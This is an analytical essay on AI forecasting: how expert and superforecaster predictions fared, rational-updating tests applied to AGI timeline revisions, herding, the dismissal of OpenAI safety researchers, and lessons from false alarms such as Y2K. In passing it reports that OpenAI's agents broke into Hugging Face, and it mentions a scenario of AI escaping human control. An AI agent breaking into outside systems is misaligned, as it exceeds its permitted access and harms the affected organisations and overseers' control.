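*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports forecasts from a monthly panel of 339 members. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18% of American work hours, about four times the level at the time of the forecast, and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. It is too early to check these forecasts. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. AI seems to have done so within a year of the paper's publication.

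Other forecasts went out of date while the survey was still open. The evaluation group METR measures the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that this figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already reached 3 hours in April.

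Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
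| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

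Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often split the difference between the new pace and the old one. He also misread how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so the next gain is likely to be more than the two points one would naturally expect.

His verdict deserves some caution because he was defending himself. After he published an article in March 2025 giving a significant chance of AGI by 2030, readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. Progress was also unusually fast during those 18 months. But he reports his own errors, and anyone can check the test scores.

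In Todd's account, company leaders were mostly the only ones who predicted too much, and they weren't far off. What they expected within six months usually happened in six to 18 months. For example, Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was perhaps true of some teams at Anthropic, but not of programmers in general. Leaders have an advantage over such short periods because they may be describing a model that their company is already testing. They do worse when success depends on more than the model. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year, but many years later there were far fewer.

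*AI 2027* was among the fastest well-known forecasts of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, 20 months of predicted progress would take about 31 months. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding around the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. At the slower pace, these events would happen in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later, because companies can't keep adding computing power and staff so quickly.

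The scenario overestimated some things and underestimated others. It had AI scoring 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It had OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion by the end of the year, and the company reached about $20 billion. Averaging all the predictions without grouping them by category would have raised the overall pace to 75%, but the two men chose the less flattering method. They graded their descriptive predictions more generously. They judged a passage about coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs "fairly accurate", though they admitted that people had not used the agents that way very much.

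### Why the two records disagree

The list of failed predictions and the recent scores partly conflict because predictions of early dates can be checked sooner than predictions of late ones. Suppose that in 1965 half of all experts expected human-level AI by 1985 and the rest expected it by 2065. In 1986 everyone could see that the first half had been wrong, but nobody could yet judge the second. Until machines reach human level, the only predicted dates that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A list of such failures would therefore make experts look like optimists even if most were pessimists.

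The opposite happens when people pick milestones that AI has just reached, as Todd did with unsolved problems in mathematics. Most forecasts then look too late, and the milestones that AI has not reached are left out. The tournament's questions avoid both problems because the organizers wrote them in advance with fixed dates and counted every answer, whether too high or too low.

Fame also affects which predictions people remember. Historians still quote Simon's forecast because it was bold and came from a founder of the field, but they rarely quote the typical respondent to the 2016 survey, who put human-level AI around 2061. Scores from panels and tournaments include such ordinary forecasters, whereas a list of the boldest claims made in 2019 would have Musk's robotaxis at the top.

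The old and new forecasts also differ in subject, since Simon predicted that machines would replace people at work, while many of the recently scored forecasts concern tests. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still train radiologists. Tests also tend to overstate progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading tests often become too easy within two years and that test questions have leaked into the data used to train models. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

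This distinction explains only part of the disagreement. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is money customers actually pay. They underestimated how much people would use AI at work too, but by a smaller margin.

Claims about society are also harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models. The organizers decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone judging from memory might well have counted it.

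### Accuracy and views on extinction

The tournament's organizers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term risk estimates to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, including those of extinction risk.

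The superforecasters predicted AI's progress less accurately than the specialists did, and they also gave a much lower median chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% against the specialists' 3%. They may have underestimated the danger for the same reason. The correlations neither support this nor fully rule it out, because the accuracy scores also covered hydrogen, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Testing the idea would require many more AI questions with known answers, and there are still too few to judge anyone's calibration on AI well.

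Even a perfect record of predicting AI's abilities would not settle the main disagreement, which is about the risk of extinction. Forecasters can predict test scores by extrapolating from earlier scores, but they have no past cases of AI causing extinction to extrapolate from. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted the pace of progress more accurately than most, but their scenario's account of how AI might escape human control remains untested.

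The underestimates weaken one common reason for calm, the belief that dangerous systems are decades away. Many AI researchers who had predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in the 2050s may have drawn some comfort from such dates. The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

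## Do experts change their minds because of evidence or because of the mood?

Forecasters who underestimated AI had good reason to revise their forecasts, and in November 2026 many did. Some of them had moved their predicted dates later during 2025, when talk of imminent AGI was going out of fashion. Someone following the evidence and someone following the mood can announce the same new date, so a single revision is weak evidence of a forecaster's reasons, though a long series of revisions can be stronger evidence.

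### How much should a rational forecaster move?

Even without knowing the right answer, economists can check whether people change their minds rationally. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that new information should, on average, make a person more certain. Someone who keeps changing her mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably reacting to something other than new information.

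Their test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when p reaches 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, over any period:

expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

If events will eventually settle the question, uncertainty ends at zero, so her expected total movement is the p(1 − p) she started with.

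The equation holds because a rational forecaster can't expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. If she thought next month's news would probably push it up, she should raise it now. Her possible next forecasts, p′, must therefore average to her present one, p. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages to zero when p′ averages to p.

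Two coin tosses illustrate this. The chance of two heads is 25%. If the first toss lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or 0% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss lands tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 20% chance, then 50%, then 20%, then 50% again. Each change is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared, so her squared changes add up to 0.27. For a rational forecaster who starts at 20%, the squared changes should add up to 0.16 on average by the time the answer is known. Hers already exceed that, and she is less certain than when she began.

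She may still be rational, because 0.16 is only an average. The chance that a rational forecaster goes from 20% to 50% can be as high as 40%, but no higher, because then her possible forecasts would average more than 20%. By the same reasoning, the chance of falling back to 20% can be up to 62.5%, and the chance of rising to 50% again up to 40%. The chance of all three moves can therefore be up to 10%. If a thousand rational forecasters received news that made these moves as likely as possible, about a hundred would look this fickle, and a critic could easily find and quote them.

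A single forecaster's path therefore proves nothing unless it is extreme. Under the simplest version of the test, for someone who starts at 50%, the squared changes in her forecast would have to add up to more than 5 before we could call her irrational with 95% confidence. That would take 56 swings between 20% and 50%. A tighter mathematical bound lowers the threshold to about 2. A single path with very little movement can never show that a forecaster is stubborn, since the dramatic news that would have moved her may not have come.

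Luck averages out over many paths. In a 2019 working version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting trait. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that ordinary people predicting their own pay moved about five times as much as the test allows.

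Experts' views can move too much because they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, so excessive movement does not prove that mood is the cause. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI experts share this habit, they will overreact to a disappointing product launch and respond too little to a major result.

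### The changing dates of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record of how its views have changed. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, are two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The table gives their medians, the dates by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

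| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument by Lifland and a colleague. Lifland: a new forecasting model, with an allowance for its mistakes |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: another researcher's review of progress in 2025. Lifland: errors in the model and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
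| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events running behind the scenario. Lifland: first results of a second model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Both: faster growth in the length of the tasks AI could complete |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Both: an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research |

The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published to correct newspaper reports. *The Guardian* had reported that a leading expert "delays timeline" for the possible destruction of humanity. It and other newspapers had compared 2027, which the group considered the most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, with a later median. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI might take decades,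 and that possibility raises the median without changing the most likely year. A note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a substantial change but smaller than the headlines implied.

His move to the end of 2029 came in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's poor reception. He credited a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had just explained his own revision. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt reported that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without the sudden jumps that Greenblatt had earlier thought quite possible. The lack of jumps is a reasonable basis for choosing a later date, and it is different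 from the complaint that AI had stalled. But the evidence and the mood both favored later dates that month, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

The reversal in 2026 was based mostly on measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites new models and an improved version of METR's test of task length. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that AI would need to complete tasks of about one year, instead of three, before it could replace a company's programmers, because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That change rests on a personal impression, and a forecaster might not have made it in a year when people were more pessimistic about AI progress.

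The largest revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expected that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

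A forecaster who gave an event a 4% chance should change her mind considerably if it really happened. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and a speed at the lower end would surprise the forecaster much less. Lifland and his colleagues published in a hurry because they thought the matter urgent, before they had worked out why their model had been wrong.

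### Did these forecasters move too much?

Augenblick and Rabin's test can't be applied directly to a series of dates. They prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person, because the size of a change can't be judged without knowing how wide the range of possibilities is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts of when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo gave this a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. A two-year change is therefore a much bigger change of mind for Kokotajlo than for Lifland.

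The test needs probabilities for one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's medians show only whether his probability was above or below 50%. It was above 50% in April 2025, at 50% in August, below it that winter, and above it again from April 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he went from 65% to 50%, 40%, 55% and then 75%. His movement would be 0.095, while his uncertainty would fall by 0.04, from 0.23 to 0.19. He would have moved more than twice as much as the average rational forecaster over the same period, but less than half as much as he should expect to move before the outcome is known.

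So the swing that looked dramatic in the newspapers may have been ordinary. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the stronger form of the test until the movements in a set of forecasts add up to at least 3. That would take about 32 histories like this one, preferably from people who do not influence one another, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss their forecasts constantly. They also changed what they were predicting, from AGI in general to AI that replaces programmers or researchers, and in August 2026 they began to assume that nobody would slow AI down on purpose.

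The timing of the changes is better evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. They hardly changed them in August, a few weeks after the break-in. If they had been following public alarm, their dates should have moved after it. Their later dates in 2025 are also defensible, since they found that events were running at only about two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

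*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A single revision is not enough to apply the test. When several groups revise their forecasts in the same month, their agreement is reassuring only if they have different evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named METR's report as the reason many people were reconsidering their dates.

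Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were a step in the right direction, but that many people were correcting an earlier failure to respond. The companies had been describing this acceleration for months, so a report confirming it should not have been a shock. He also worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. Both complaints can be fair, because people who ignore accumulating evidence when nobody around them takes it seriously, then accept it all at once when everyone does, will react too little and then too much.

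### Learning from one another

Some forecasters say that other people influenced their estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential study of AI timelines, moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, and attributed the change largely to thinking and conversations rather than events in the world. Lifland had moved his estimate to 2038 by January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suspects that faster progress contributed, and perhaps Cotra's revision too. A few months later he moved it to 2035, and recalls doing so because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In early 2025, Kokotajlo added a year to his estimate because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him.

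Listening to others is often sensible, because a colleague may have seen a result that you have not, and the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual's. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave some weight to the company researchers who expected AI to automate AI research soon. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the expectations of those who did were some evidence for it. They also noted that many other researchers expected it later.

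When experts persuade one another, outsiders can count the same evidence several times. If Cotra persuades Lifland and Lifland persuades Kokotajlo, three experts agree, but they may have only one set of reasons among them. Economists call it herding when people follow others and set aside what they know. These forecasters have documented their influence on one another, but nobody has measured how much of their agreement that influence explains.

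People may also share a view because of who joins the field. In 2021 Lifland discounted the short timelines of people in AI safety because those who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on its dangers. His own median was then 2060, and discounting their views probably made him slower to accept good evidence. The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much the specialists and superforecasters differed in background. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, and 44% of the specialists and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk. The groups moved in different circles, but these figures can't show whether those circles made the specialists more worried or worried people sought them out.

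Careers and funding could push experts' judgments in either direction. It would be awkward for the head of an AI safety organization to conclude that the danger is small, or for an engineer with shares in an AI company to conclude that it is large. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow the same people's forecasts as they changed jobs. For example, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, 2022. He had new colleagues there and could see unreleased work. His median stayed at 2027 for months after he left in 2024, so he was not simply holding his employer's opinion while it paid him, although the people he met there may have had a lasting effect.

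### Distance, familiarity and argument

MacKenzie's certainty trough describes another way a person's position can affect confidence. He proposed it in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who measured the missiles' accuracy knew how uncertain some of the figures were. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but did not do the measuring had the fewest doubts, and outsiders, especially supporters of rival weapons, had the most. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle. Brown and Michael saw the same pattern in their interviews on animal transplants.

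The pattern isn't universal. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modelers and reported in 2005 that some of them were less alert to their models' faults than nearby scientists who used the results, perhaps because people can grow attached to what they build.

If the trough applies to AI, company leaders, investors and ministers should be more confident than the researchers who train and test the models. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence fits this pattern when the question is whether companies can keep AI safe. But many of the people closest to the work are among the most confident that AI will soon be very powerful, and lately they have been more accurate than outsiders. Nobody has measured how AI experts' confidence varies with their distance from the work, so the trough remains only a plausible idea for AI.

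Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer to testing whether evidence changes experts' minds, though it measured familiarity with ideas rather than changes of opinion. Field asked how well people knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of the experts who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest.

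Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the terms from their work and were far more worried than everyone else, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied. The abstract also says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

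Field randomly gave participants one of four passages: Russell's explanation of the danger, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid, frightening account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news story that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the frightening account raised concern no more than the news story did. This is some evidence against ignorance being the main cause of low concern, but only 87 people reached the final part, and a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment.

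The 2022 tournament was much stronger. From June to October, 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters worked first in separate teams and then together. The organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasion, and participants exchanged millions of words. Yet the two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI barely changed, and the gap between them remained wide.

Some participants have explained why. People were tired by the time the two groups met, and written comment threads made it hard to find out what others assumed. Team loyalty may have made them defensive. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

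This result is evidence against the simple idea that experts drift toward whatever the people around them think. They seem to have resisted the other group, though they may still have followed their own. It also shows that arguments do little to change minds when both sides already know the facts and disagree about what they mean. New results were more persuasive that summer. In July 2022 Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated AI's scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests in the tournament. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against scores like these, so a person's temperament and company can have more influence.

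### What employees may say

Outsiders depend on company staff for much of their evidence, so a company that makes its staff cautious about speaking can change the opinions experts express even if no one changes their mind. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) covers the next ten days of the dispute. The three published a letter on October 8 denying misconduct, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

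OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

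The published statements do not show who is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential material and also apply it more harshly to people whose work embarrasses it. The three researchers had an interest in defending their reputations, and OpenAI had an interest in denying that it punishes dissent.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, whichever side is right. The letter's signatories, who had already left, feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Nobody has measured whether staff fell silent. If they did, outsiders would hear less from worried employees who want to keep their jobs, and relatively more from company spokespeople and people who have resigned. Forecasts would also be less well informed. The revisions of November 2026 relied heavily on what METR had learned about progress inside Anthropic, and an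 evaluator can learn such things only if employees feel free to answer its questions.

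## How much should a failed warning count against the next one?

It is reasonable to trust someone less after they have raised many false alarms. How much less depends on how confident the earlier warnings were and on whether the new one relies on the same reasoning. People who doubt a new warning about AI often go further and say that others have always predicted doom and have always been wrong, but some predicted disasters did happen.

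### The coffee argument

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, responded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to an online thread implying that fears of AI will prove groundless because past fears of coffee did. He replied that the coffee example shows only that some fears are groundless, which everybody already knew. People have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. To use coffee as evidence about AI, someone would have to show that groundless panics outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this, and that it may be impossible.

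Alexander found the same flaw in an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell's story shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but not that they are wrong about superintelligence. Alexander also points out that we learn almost nothing from an example if the person offering it went looking for one. The coffee story is a poor example too, because the kings who feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution were partly right.

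Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* came closest to the count Alexander wanted. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental dangers. In about a third the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Only four were clear false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, which caused some deaths.

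Hansen and Tickner's count shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but not how often warnings are false. They counted only cases in which a government had acted, so they left out the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents. They also wrote for a European Environment Agency series about ignored warnings, and its editors favored precaution.

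### What a run of false alarms shows

One forecaster's record is easier to judge than the whole history of warnings. Suppose a forecaster warns of five unrelated dangers, giving each a 20% chance of happening, and none happens. She may be reliable, meaning that events happen as often as she says, or alarmist, meaning that only 2% of the dangers she warns about happen, whatever number she gives. Suppose also that we thought the two equally likely before she gave the warnings.

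The probability of five non-events in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, if the forecaster is reliable and 0.98⁵, or 90%, if she is an alarmist. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is reliable falls from 50% to 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.90), or about 27%. The table compares this with two other records.

| Her record | Probability if reliable | Probability if alarmist | Chance that she is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five warnings at 20%, none came true | 33% | 90% | 27% |
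| Five warnings at 20%, one came true | 41% | 9% | 82% |
| One prediction at 95%, which failed | 5% | 98% | 5% |

One failed warning at 95% confidence reduces trust in a forecaster as much as about 15 failed warnings at 20%, because a reliable forecaster would rarely be wrong when she was that sure. One success among five warnings at 20% is strong evidence in her favor, although a hostile critic could say she was wrong four times out of five.

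Her record also affects how seriously to take her next warning. If she gives another danger a 20% chance, we should combine the two possibilities (27% × 20% + 73% × 2%) and put the danger at about 7%. Before her five failures, we would have put it at 11%. If she had instead failed once, on a warning she gave a 95% chance, we would put it at about 3%.

These numbers are invented, and real forecasters don't fall into two types. The calculation also requires stated probabilities, which most warnings lack. Someone who says only that a disaster "could" happen loses no credibility when it doesn't, which is a good reason to give such a warning little weight.

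### When to act on a warning that is probably false

A warning can be probably false and still worth acting on. If protection costs C whether or not the disaster comes, and an unprotected person would lose L, then going without protection costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the disaster. Protection is therefore worth buying when

p > C ÷ L

If heeding a warning costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, it is worth heeding when its chance of being right is above 2%. At a probability just above that, about 98 warnings in 100 will look false, yet someone who heeds all 100 pays 100 and avoids losses of slightly more than 100. It can therefore be reasonable to act on a warning we think is probably wrong. The forecaster who failed five times is still above this threshold, since we should give her next warning about a 7% chance of being right. Even after her failure at 95%, the 3% we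 give her next warning is high enough to act on.

The rule assumes that protection works completely. If it removes only a tenth of the danger, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. This matters for AI because forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A long international pause might reduce the danger far more, but it would also have much larger downsides, such as delaying new medicines.

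The rule also gives strange results when the loss is human extinction. A large enough loss justifies almost any expense at almost any probability, so anyone with a frightening story could use the rule to demand unlimited money. Alexander calls this Pascalian reasoning, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth betting on, and says nobody has a good theory of where it begins. The best safeguard is to ask what evidence supports the probability before multiplying it by the loss. Estimates of 10% from people who build AI are well above the range where this problem is worst, but they need evidence too.

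### Y2K and the problem of prevention

When people act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been false, or their action may have prevented the harm. The Y2K bug is the standard example. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates and payments. In the 1990s people feared that power, banking and air traffic systems would fail when 2000 began. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and little went wrong.

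Martyn Thomas, who led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the repairs prevented serious failures. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks forward in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Some faults escaped repair. From January 2000, a hospital system in England miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Thomas concedes that religious sects and consultants with services to sell, among others, exaggerated the threat.

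In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was wasted. Small firms, Italy and much of Eastern Europe had prepared far less than big American companies, and they also had little trouble. He adds that there was evidence beforehand, because Gartner had expected about a third of the failures to happen during 1999, and no critical system failed that year. Quiggin's reputation was also at stake, because he had publicly dismissed the scare before the date.

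Italy is a weaker example than Quiggin suggests. By one estimate that Thomas quotes, Italians spent about $97 per telephone line on the Y2K problem in 1999, half what Americans spent. Late starters also benefited from earlier work, because suppliers had already corrected their products and the price of repairing a line of code had fallen from a dollar or two to a few cents. This explanation works less well for small firms that did nothing.

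Inspections provide better evidence than comparisons between countries, because they show what would have happened without repairs. In July 1998 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson estimated a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than two days. The university's departments and colleges then checked everything from hospital equipment to door locks. Three weeks before the deadline, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults they found would have done serious harm if ignored until January. He wrote that journalists had given his warnings "massive coverage" but found his reassurance boring. His survey could not rule out trouble at banks or power companies, whose systems he had not inspected.

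American tests gave similar results. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), analysts had expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. The committee still judged the country's $100 billion well spent. Under the cost-loss rule, if Americans faced Anderson's 5% risk and repairs removed all of it, the expense was justified only if the disaster would have cost more than $2 trillion, about a fifth of a year's national output. The repairs also had other benefits, such as replacing obsolete systems.

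The warning about faulty software was therefore correct, but the warning that society would collapse was almost certainly false. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that almost no peer-reviewed research had assessed the spending.

Prevention changes the earlier calculation. If precautions avert half of the disasters that would otherwise occur, a reliable forecaster's 20% warnings come true only 10% of the time, and an alarmist's 1%. Five non-events then lower the chance that she is reliable to 38%, not 27%. If precautions always worked, we would learn nothing about her from the non-events. Quiggin notes that this is convenient for people who raise alarms, because they can credit their own advice whenever nothing happens. The claim that precautions worked needs a check, such as an inspection of what would have failed, or an experiment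 like the mouse studies that tested fears about recombinant DNA.

### Warnings that nobody survives to record

Every past warning of human extinction was false or premature, since otherwise nobody would be alive to assess it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from the historical record therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. If they are right, humanity's survival so far does little to discredit people who predicted extinction.

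In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. He compares two ways to study a diet. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 will find that none of them has died of a heart attack, which is no evidence about their diet. But if he picks people at random when they are young and all of them reach 100, their survival is good evidence for the diet. Everyone he meets at the end is alive in both cases, so that alone can't make their survival worthless as evidence.

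Thomas concludes that humanity's long survival does show that the risk from natural catastrophes is low. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving the roughly 3,000 centuries since our species appeared would be less than one in a trillion. At 0.01% per century, it would be about 74%. His argument is the more convincing one. Someone who has eaten from an unlabeled jar every day for a year has good reason to think it contains no poison, even though she would not be alive to notice if it did.

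On this view, extinction warnings lose credibility when they fail, just as other warnings do. But our survival is evidence only about dangers that were present at the time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Machines more capable than people have never existed, so we can learn very little about how dangerous they would be from the 300,000 years we have survived without them.

### Five warnings or one?

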